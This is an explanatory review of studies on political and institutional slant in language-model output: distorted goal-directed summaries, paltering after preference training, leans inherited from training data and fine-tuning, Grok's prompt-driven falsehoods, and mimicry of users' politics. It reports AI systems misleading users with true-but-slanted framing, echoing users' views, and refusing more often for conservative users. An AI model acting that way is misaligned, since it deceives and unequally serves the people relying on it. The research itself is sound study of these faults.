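| Model | Selection | Emphasis | Ordering | Specificity loss | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
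| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek v4 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek v4 (thinking) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B (thinking) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
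| Qwen3 14B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 14B (thinking) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 32B (thinking) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Selection moved between −0.004 and 0.031. Dropping one adverse fact moves the score by 0.33, so even the highest score, from Llama 3.1 8B, is equivalent to losing one extra adverse fact in about every 11 summaries. Framing moved most, by 0.20 on average, which is equivalent to changing one statement in five from neutral wording to wording that helped the institution. Ordering moved by 0.11 on average, equivalent to about one of the nine pairs changing places. The framing shift was statistically significant for all 12 configurations, the ordering shift for 11 and the emphasis shift for seven. A typical summary was therefore much milder than the campaign's version of the minimum-wage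 facts.

The selection score doesn't show a small rise in omissions, because it measures only the balance between the two sides. Of 1,920 neutral summaries, 62 left out at least one fact. The number was 137 when the models had a goal. The models also dropped some favourable facts, but more of the extra omissions were of adverse facts.

Larger models did not reliably distort less, and neither did models that reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised DeepSeek's framing shift from 0.17 to 0.30 but slightly lowered Qwen3 32B's average distortion across the five measures.

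The subject made a clearer difference. Distortion was greatest in the media, workplace and finance scenarios, lower in public policy, and close to zero in law for most models. Giannouris and colleagues suggest that the media, workplace and finance scenarios resemble familiar kinds of persuasive writing, such as a company winning support for a reorganisation, while legal writing requires caution. They did not test this explanation.

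The goals in JANUS belong to institutions that want more enrolment, approval or trust, even in the public policy scenarios, and JANUS does not compare left-wing goals with right-wing ones. A model that describes an insurance plan too favourably on request may have no political lean. Its answer shows only that it can slant a set of facts without leaving many out, a skill that ideological framing would need.

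### How reliable the scores are

The researchers checked Qwen's judgments by scoring a sample by hand. They agreed with Qwen in 587 of 600 decisions about whether a sentence contained a particular fact. Most of these decisions were easy, since a typical sentence contains only one of the six facts or none. Qwen missed 11 of the 65 facts that the researchers found, mainly where a summary had compressed or paraphrased them. If models paraphrase more when they have a goal, some of the extra omissions may be facts that Qwen missed.

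Wording is harder to judge. Qwen and the researchers gave the same framing verdict in 79 of 100 cases. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced Qwen as the judge for two of the models, the framing shift grew from 0.185 to 0.294 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.234 to 0.315 for Llama 3.1 8B. The shift was in the same direction with both judges, but its size depended heavily on which one did the scoring.

Another possible flaw is that only the neutral instruction included a sentence limiting models to the facts provided. In a retest of the same two models without that sentence, the ordering shift shrank by about a quarter for Qwen3 8B and a third for Llama 3.1 8B but remained significant. The other measures barely changed.

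Two people also compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was written with a goal. They could see all six facts and said which summary, if either, gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted. They chose the summary with the goal 56% of the time among the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, compared with 14% among the 25 with the lowest. Higher scores therefore tend to go with summaries that people consider misleading. But even in the high-scoring group, the annotators often did not pick the summary with the goal, although they could check it against the evidence, which an ordinary reader can't do.

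JANUS did not measure what such a reader would come to believe. Costello and colleagues came closer in their conspiracy experiments. When they told GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory using only accurate arguments, belief in it still rose by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.9 points when the model was free to lie. Their fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Despite the instruction, about 6% of the model's claims were false, so true statements may not account for the whole increase.

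### Summaries without an assigned goal

Most people who ask for a summary do not tell the model which side to take. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested this more ordinary situation at the University of California San Diego. Six models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN, and GPT-4o-mini labelled every original and every summary positive, neutral or negative. The main measure is the share of summaries whose label differs from the original's:

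framing change = (number of summaries with a different label) / (number of summaries)

The average was 26.4%, but the rate varied widely between models. Four older models changed the label of 22% to 26% of the interviews, while the newer Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 4B changed 42% and 46%.

About 10% of summaries drew noticeably more on the opening third of the text than on the middle. A model that summarizes a news interview this way could report an accusation made at the start and neglect a rebuttal that came later.

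Some of the measured framing changes could easily be labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched reviewers' own star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabels 8% of texts, and its errors on reviews and summaries are independent, it will mislabel at least one text in about 15% of review-summary pairs. Three of the six models changed the framing of reviews at about that rate, between 14.5% and 16% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, because a confusing review is likely to produce a confusing summary, so the share of mislabelled pairs is probably below 15%.

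The tone also shifted in different directions. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks down the changes for the four older models. Between 9% and 13% of interview summaries went from negative to neutral, and 7% to 9% went from neutral to negative. In the review summaries, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

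In the study's best-known experiment, seventy people read either original product reviews or model-written summaries and said whether they would buy the product. They chose to buy in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. The claim that people are "32% more likely" to buy comes from this result, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 62%. People were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

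Every summary in the experiment had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* opens with the 32% figure and mentions only later that the researchers had picked extreme examples. In the earlier version's breakdown, only about 4% of review summaries made this change. The experiment is good evidence that a summary with the wrong tone can change a decision, but it does not show that summaries in general make people buy more. Most of the changes went in other directions, so the overall effect could be quite different.

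One peer reviewer objected that any summary involves choices about emphasis and that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues accepted that they could not say whether models distort more than people do, but argued that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers are not an option.

### Political slant in news summaries

Sentiment is a poor guide to political slant, because a negative summary can favour either side. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) measured slant directly in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They had the AI features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet summarise 13,777 articles from 15 US news outlets. A language model then rated every article and summary for ideological slant and for stance towards each party.

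The summaries were mostly less slanted than the articles. The browsers toned down 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and about 95% of neutral articles stayed neutral. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) also found that summaries by nine models tended towards the centre.

The browsers did not tone down all partisan coverage equally, however:

| Stance of the article | Share with a more neutral summary |
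|---|---|
| Favourable to Republicans | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 22.6% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 33.3% |

When the browsers summarised articles, they were nearly twice as likely to drop praise of Republicans as criticism of them, but they dropped praise and criticism of Democrats at almost the same rate. The Republican gap appeared in all three browsers and was widest in Edge, which also toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues examined examples by hand and think the gap may come from how the articles are written. If writers tend to praise Republicans with loaded adjectives but criticise them by reporting events, a summary that removes adjectives and keeps events will remove more of the praise. The browsers' method would then be even-handed, but people who read only the summaries would still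 see a larger share of the criticism than of the praise.

A more neutral summary can be less accurate. If an article presents strong evidence that a politician broke the law, a summary that softens the accusation gives readers a false impression of the evidence. The browser study measured distance from political neutrality, so this summary would count as an improvement.

### Misleading answers after preference training

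*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models learn to mislead when developers train them to please people. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or preference training, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If people rate good news highly, a model can get high ratings by leaving out bad news.

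The researchers compared two small Llama models before and after this kind of training, which was designed to increase users' immediate satisfaction. In the main test, an assistant had access to the features of several products, while the shopper could see only the prices. Another model checked each answer for four faults: paltering (misleading with true statements), unverified claims, vague "weasel words" and empty rhetoric. After the training, satisfaction rose, but so did paltering (by 57.8%) and unverified claims (by 55.6%). Paltering rose much less in a broader set of advice scenarios (7.9%) and on political questions (4.1%).

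Paltering also did more damage after the training, going from about as harmful as unverified claims to clearly worse. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each fault reduced the value of shoppers' choices, with the other three held constant. The loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, while the loss from unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 before and 0.53 after).

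Like JANUS, the study found that a conflict of interest makes answers more misleading. When a prompt told a model to serve both the user and a company, all four faults became more common. For example, paltering by GPT-4o-mini rose by 9.7%. On political questions, weasel words were by far the most common fault, appearing in 36% to 83% of answers to opinion questions, depending on the model. When the researchers added a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint to the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B went from no paltering to paltering in 19% of answers.

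These rates may be unreliable because the human raters hardly agreed on what counted as a fault. Their agreement scored between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The automatic judge matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time, but a majority means little when raters agree so rarely. The large increase in the shopping test is probably real, because a comparison with the known product features also showed that the trained model made far more unfounded positive claims. The 4.1% increase on political questions is much less certain, and the four categories do not measure which political side an answer favours.

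## How training and developers' instructions introduce a lean

A political lean can enter a chatbot at four points: the text it first learns from, the training that teaches it how to answer people, any later fine-tuning for a particular job, and the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. *Latent bias* is unrequested slant in a model's default answers. *Prompted bias* is slant that results from instructing a model to take a side. Users who can't see the developer's instructions can't easily tell which kind they are seeing.

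Models lean left in most tests. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three political questionnaires. On the best known, the Political Compass, about 96% of the models came out economically left and socially libertarian. The models also labelled the political bias of 1,063 news articles, and their questionnaire scores did not significantly predict their mistakes. With only 26 models, the test could have missed a modest link, but a lean on a questionnaire is weak evidence of how a model will handle a different task.

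### The training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They took large samples from six datasets and had two language models label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset.

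| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Example answers, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | Preference training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

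The true imbalance may be larger, because when the two models were tested on news articles labelled by people, they identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. A separate count, based on the known politics of news outlets, showed the same tilt in the three pretraining datasets it covered.

The researchers then compared the data with the models' own positions on eight policy areas, such as welfare, migration and the environment. For the data, they calculated:

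stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

*S* is the number of documents that support a policy and *O* is the number that oppose it, so 60 documents in favour and 40 against give a stance of 0.2. The models' stances come from 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The average correlation between the documents' stances and the models' stances was 0.88.

This fits the idea that models absorb the politics of their training text, but the correlations cannot prove it. Each covers eight policy areas, and Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant. The four pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably correlate about as well with another model's training data as with its own.

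Changing a model's training text and observing how its answers change would give better evidence. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *State media control influences large language models*, using text that favours a government rather than the left or the right. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a small open model that had seen little Chinese, on one of three collections: news articles scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese questions about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The other two collections had a weaker effect in the same direction.

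After training on 64,000 articles, the difference appeared even in basic descriptions of China. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web text both answered yes. The model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy", repeating both the government's definition of democracy and its conclusion that China is democratic.

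Commercial models learn from a far larger mixture of text that their developers do not publish, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence of state media in it. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with state-scripted or state-curated articles, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named certain political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%. Commercial models could also complete between 3% and 10% of distinctive state-media phrases from their first ten words. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models complete such phrases at substantially higher rates than the models the team tested for the paper in 2023 and 2024.

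The pattern extended to 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. Ordinary people in those countries may also write more favourably about their governments, so this part of the evidence is only a correlation. Censorship can have a similar effect by removing text. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained word embeddings on the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike and on Chinese Wikipedia. Word embeddings represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it, and the two sets associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action.

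State media make up little of the English web. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The share jumped recently mainly because independent public broadcasters blocked the crawlers. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages, so state-controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%. State media can make up a much larger share in languages with less text online. They account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, and more than half of those pages come from state-controlled outlets.

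### Example answers and preference training

After pretraining, developers train a model further on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) compared three models before and after this further training. Each version voted 100 times in a simulated contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Mixtral chose Biden 47 times before the further training and 100 times after it. Llama 3 70B went from 85 to 100, and Qwen 1.5 chose Biden every time both before and after. The models also described Biden's policies more warmly than Trump's, and the gap was wider after the further training.

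Some of the lean was in which questions the models refused to answer. Across 18 trained models, the refusal rate was 35.6% for questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies and 16.9% for the same questions about Trump's. A voter who asked about the drawbacks of both candidates' policies would more often get an answer only about Trump's than only about Biden's.

The comparison cannot show which step of training caused the shift, and the shift is not always simply to the left. In Sakhawat's test of Llama 3 70B, training moved the model's economic score on the Political Compass left, from −0.49 to −4.24, but made its social score less libertarian, from −4.31 to −2.72.

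Preference training usually relies on a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's choices between answers to score new ones, so any lean in its scores can pass into the chatbot. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

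Raters who prefer left-leaning answers would produce this result, but they are unlikely to be the only cause, because OLMo 3 already took the same side on most issues before any post-training. Its example answers, which train the model through imitation rather than ratings, also took stronger stances than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues.

### Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data

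Companies often adapt a finished model to their own business by training it on a few dozen or a few hundred examples. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (July 2026), Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat tested whether a slant in such examples would spread to other subjects. They wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were dry and factually defensible, did not mention parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

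To measure the effect, they asked the models about subjects absent from the training, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the researchers calculated:

shift = average score after training − average score before

They repeated the experiment with data that a business might plausibly use.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
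|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Workplace advice with a diversity focus | 50 | +0.152 |

Training the model on 50 answers about hiring and performance reviews moved its politics nearly as far as training it on 200 left-leaning answers about economics. Even training a model to recommend country music moved it right on unrelated subjects, while training one to recommend pop and hip-hop moved it left. The researchers suggest that the model infers what sort of person would give such answers and then answers other questions as that person would, but they did not test this directly.

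Five training examples placed in the prompt of an unmodified GPT-4.1 usually moved its answers in the same direction as training did, but moved them much less on other subjects. A developer could try this before training as an easy way to detect shifts, though it would miss some of them.

The direction of the shift is well supported. Judges from three other providers gave almost identical results, and so did a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Its size is less certain in models other than GPT-4.1. On Gemma 3 12B, an open model, the economics data produced shifts of only +0.09 and −0.04. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one.

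The researchers also report extreme answers, such as support for genetic explanations of racial gaps in IQ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning economics model's extremity rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts designed to draw out far-right views, but also from 0.11 to 0.31 on those designed to draw out far-left views. Some of the change therefore looks like weakened safeguards rather than ideology.

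The results most relevant to misinformation came from training on health datasets. One contained scientifically accurate food-safety advice in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of "clean" and "contaminated" food. Another promoted supplements using only research-backed claims, selected to make a sale. The researchers then presented the models with users who held dangerous delusions and scored how firmly each model pushed back. The score fell from 0.74 for the original GPT-4.1 to 0.58 after training on the wellness advice and 0.59 after training on the supplement copy. In both cases, training on true statements presented with a slant made the model less willing to correct users' false beliefs.

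### Standing instructions

A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the developer adds to every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The developer can change it in minutes without retraining the model. The consequences of such changes were visible twice in 2025 in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

For several hours on 14 May, Grok told users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. The claims were false. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish its prompts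 from then on.

In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that some media information was biased. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot soon afterwards called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* gives xAI's account that a software update late on 7 July then restored old instructions for 16 hours. Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI tested the instructions to find the lines responsible, and Willison (2025) reproduces the three it named, none of which mentioned a party or a policy. One told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

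The New York Times measured the effect of the prompts more systematically by putting 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC to Grok, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Replaying old prompts isolates the effect of instructions better than comparing two separately trained models, so this is good evidence that instructions alone can shift a chatbot's politics, although xAI evidently could not control the direction on every subject.

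Governments can also require developers to restrict what their models discuss. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that China does so by regulation. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Grok, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France for national favouritism. In March 2025, each model rated six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on four policy areas.

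The models showed little simple loyalty to their home countries. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, and higher in simplified Chinese than in English, but it rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi. Mistral rated Macron no more favorably than its rivals did. Grok rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy highly while Musk was attacking him. DeepSeek's written reasoning did mention a need to avoid comment on Xi's domestic policies, which suggests the influence of a rule rather than the training text. The effects of rules and training text are generally hard to separate because a developer's home region affects the choice of text, the languages and the moderation rules, as *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out.

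Chang and colleagues also tested whether favouring a leader makes a model more likely to accept false claims. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to regard each leader, on the same five-point scale, and then asked how much the models agreed with false or misleading statements. The more favourable the assigned attitude, the more the models agreed with falsehoods that flattered the leader, such as the claim that Trump did not lose the 2020 election. The pattern was weaker and less regular for hostile falsehoods, particularly in GPT-4o.

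This shows that an instruction to like a politician can affect a model's factual claims, but not that a model's own mild preferences do the same, because a model told that it adores Trump may be role-playing. The test also used only one flattering and one hostile statement for each leader.

### Why so many models lean left

The mix of training text and raters' preferences could each explain the common left lean. Accuracy could also explain it, if the evidence on some questions is closer to one party's position. A model that learned to answer accurately would then appear to take that party's side.

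The accuracy explanation comes from a second experiment, in which Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of the Pythia model and four datasets of everyday, encyclopedic and scientific facts, from which they removed the little political content they found. Of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, 11 gave higher average scores to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones, and the larger models usually leaned further left. Because the training used no human preference ratings, the raters who supply such data cannot have caused this lean.

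Accuracy does not explain the pattern across topics well either. If it caused the leftward lean, the lean should be strong on climate change, where scientific evidence contradicts some claims common on the right. But the terms of the published regression add up to a leftward gap on climate less than a third the size of the gap on labour unions, where people disagree largely about values. The models favoured the right on the death penalty. Ceron's models also took sides on many questions that have no factually correct answer, such as whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week.

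Fulay and colleagues checked whether simple word patterns, such as more negatives in both false and right-leaning statements, could explain the lean. They found this plausible for only one of the four datasets and left the cause open. A subtler possibility is that factual, scientific prose and left-leaning views often appear together in the pretraining text, so a model that learns to reward the prose may also reward the views. The fine-tuning study makes this more plausible, since its models generalized from country music to conservative politics. But training on its balanced economics answers, which were also in academic prose, moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right, so a scholarly tone does not always push a model left.

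The later work favours the training text as the source of the initial direction, with post-training often making the lean stronger. That is still mostly an inference from correlations and from before-and-after comparisons in which several things changed at once. Three experiments would test the explanations more directly:

- **Training text:** pretrain identical models on text with different proportions of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, and give them all the same post-training. If the text is responsible, their answers should diverge.
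- **Raters:** have Democrats and Republicans rate the same pairs of answers, then use each group's ratings to train a copy of the same base model. Any difference between the copies would come from the raters.
- **Accuracy:** ask questions with settled answers, half of which support claims popular on the left and half claims popular on the right. A model that leans only because it is accurate should do equally well on both halves.

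The Just Facts audit was a rough version of the accuracy test. If its answer key is sound, accuracy alone cannot explain why ChatGPT did worse on left-wing falsehoods than on right-wing ones.

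## How the user's wording and the cited sources shape the answer

Two voters who ask the same trained model about the same law can get answers that favour opposite sides, perhaps because they worded the question differently or told the chatbot different things about themselves. A chatbot with web search also bases much of its answer on the pages it finds, some of which may come from a campaign.

### Shifts in stance with the wording of a question

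*Ideological mimicry* occurs when a model shifts its stated position towards the politics signalled by the user's words or identity. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for it with the POLI-SHIFT question set. The questions cover ten contentious topics, such as abortion, gun control and the war in Ukraine, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some topics apply in only one or two of the countries, so there are 23 combinations of topic and country. The baseline questions come from national election surveys, which avoid partisan language.

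Their first treatment changed only the contested terms in a question. One version of a British question asks whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The matching version uses "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation" instead.

In the second treatment, the question contained a political premise. One American question was "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?", and its counterpart was about how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits. In the third treatment, the original survey question followed a short biography of the user, which gave the person's ideology, race, gender, age and education in one of 2,700 combinations.

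For the first two treatments, the models answered both by choosing from a five-point scale and by writing up to 50 words. Three of the ten models also served as judges and scored the written answers on the same scale, without knowing which model had written an answer or which version of the question had produced it. The researchers designated one side of each issue "pro", such as support for aid to Ukraine, and calculated:

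shift = average stance after "pro" wording − average stance after "anti" wording

A positive shift means the model moved towards the side whose language it was given. The averages below are calculated from each model's published results and separate the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the three closed ones.

| Treatment | Answer format | Open-weight models | Closed models | All ten |
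|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested terms | Multiple choice | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Contested terms | Written answer | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Premises | Multiple choice | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Premises | Written answer | 1.68 | 1.22 | 1.55 |

Across both formats, contested terms shifted answers by an average of 0.74 points and premises by 1.14. Every model's answers moved in the expected direction under both treatments. Contested terms had the largest effect on questions about Gaza (1.10) and gun control (1.01) and the smallest on questions about immigration (0.28).

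A shift of that size can make an answer more or less firm without moving it to the other side of the issue. So for the matched pairs of terms, the researchers also counted how often the two answers fell on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint. This happened in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones.

The difference between open and closed models is less clear than it appears from those two figures. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, close to the open-weight average of 24.0%, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. Reversals were rarer in written answers, at 9.8% for the open-weight models, but that rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which language model scored them. The average shifts depended much less on the scorer.

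### What the shifts measure

A model that changes its stance on whether Britain should arm Ukraine has not necessarily made a factual error, because either answer to that policy question is an opinion. The two versions of the question also differ slightly in meaning, since someone who accepts that an invasion was unprovoked has a better reason to help the country under attack. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that loaded terms carry such assumptions. But the user's choice of words adds no information about the war, so a well-informed adviser would give much the same answer to both versions.

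The premise results are harder to interpret. In the multiple-choice version, the models rated their agreement with separate statements, and the researchers reversed the scores for the "anti" ones. If *P* is a model's average agreement with the "pro" statements and *A* its average agreement with the "anti" statements, both from 1 to 5, then:

shift = *P* − (6 − *A*) = *P* + *A* − 6

For the open-weight models, *P* was 4.29 and *A* was 2.47, which gives a shift of 0.76 points. Suppose a model's position is that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive and that immigration depresses some wages. It might rate both statements 4, which would give a shift of 2 points even though its position had not changed.

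In about a fifth of the topic and country combinations, the open-weight models on average agreed with the statements from both sides, and those combinations accounted for 38% of the total shift. In 71% of combinations, the models stayed on one side, agreeing with the "pro" statements and disagreeing with the "anti" ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore describe the result as a difference in agreement, not a change in policy preference.

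The written answers have a related problem, because a model that simply answers a question about how immigration depresses wages will write something that scores as opposed to immigration. With only 50 words, it has little room both to explain the argument and to say that the premise is disputed. The 1.55-point shift may therefore show that models answer the question as asked, which is a fault only if the reader needed to know that the premise was doubtful.

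The biographies avoid this difficulty because the question stays the same word for word. When a user claimed to be liberal instead of conservative, the open-weight models' stances moved by 0.83 to 1.48 points, compared with 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects, so the models responded much more to declared politics than to demographic clues about it. Some of this may be role-play, because the prompts go straight from "I am a Black man in my 40s" to "Do you favor", and a model could read that as a request to answer on the man's behalf.

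Some models declined to answer instead of shifting their answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave no usable rating for 41% of the biography prompts, even after repeated attempts, and failed more often when the user was conservative. A conservative user would then get no answer to a question that the model might have answered for a liberal user.

The study used single questions in English, so it can't show what happens over a long conversation or when a chatbot remembers a user's earlier remarks. It also did not test how the answers affect users. Its results complicate the questionnaire finding that most models lean left, because a score from one set of questions describes how a model answers that wording from that apparent user. "Pro" wording moved the models further from their baseline (0.74 points) than "anti" wording did (0.23), which might mean that a model follows a user more readily in the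 direction it already leans, though the study's design can't confirm this.

### From a shifted stance to a false belief

Mimicry becomes misinformation when an answer accepts a false or one-sided premise without saying so. The invented law leaves voters with fewer early voting days but slightly more total hours. Suppose a voter asks, "Why did the state cut early voting hours?" If the chatbot just lists the sponsors' stated reasons, it may report each one accurately, but the voter will still believe that the hours went down. Starting the answer by saying that total hours rose would prevent this.

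A one-sided premise is harder to handle. The question "How does the law take early voting days away from people?" has a true premise, because the law does remove four days. A helpful answer has to explain this and add the longer daily hours, which the voter did not ask about. A model that follows the user's framing closely will tend to omit the longer hours.

Chatbots can be fairly good at rejecting premises that are plainly false. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 false stories spread by China, Iran, Russia or their allies. In July 2026, they asked six chatbots with web access a neutral question about each story and a leading one that assumed it was true. All six corrected a leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

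On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR also found that chatbots left stories completely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did so more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context.

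Some failures followed the pattern of the early voting example. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI did say it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, after many readers would have accepted the story or stopped reading.

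Chatbots probably performed close to their best on this test, because NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. US House races often meet these conditions, since few outlets may cover them and each campaign has a strong reason to publish.

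### Partisan sites that look like local news

Journalists call partisan sites that imitate local newspapers "pink slime". GBH's *Local editors worry pink slime journalism poses real danger* (2025) describes one, North Boston News, whose stories carry the byline "staff" or the names of reporters who don't seem to exist. Someone who knows the area might recognise such a site as an impostor, but a chatbot user sees only a plausible name beside a link.

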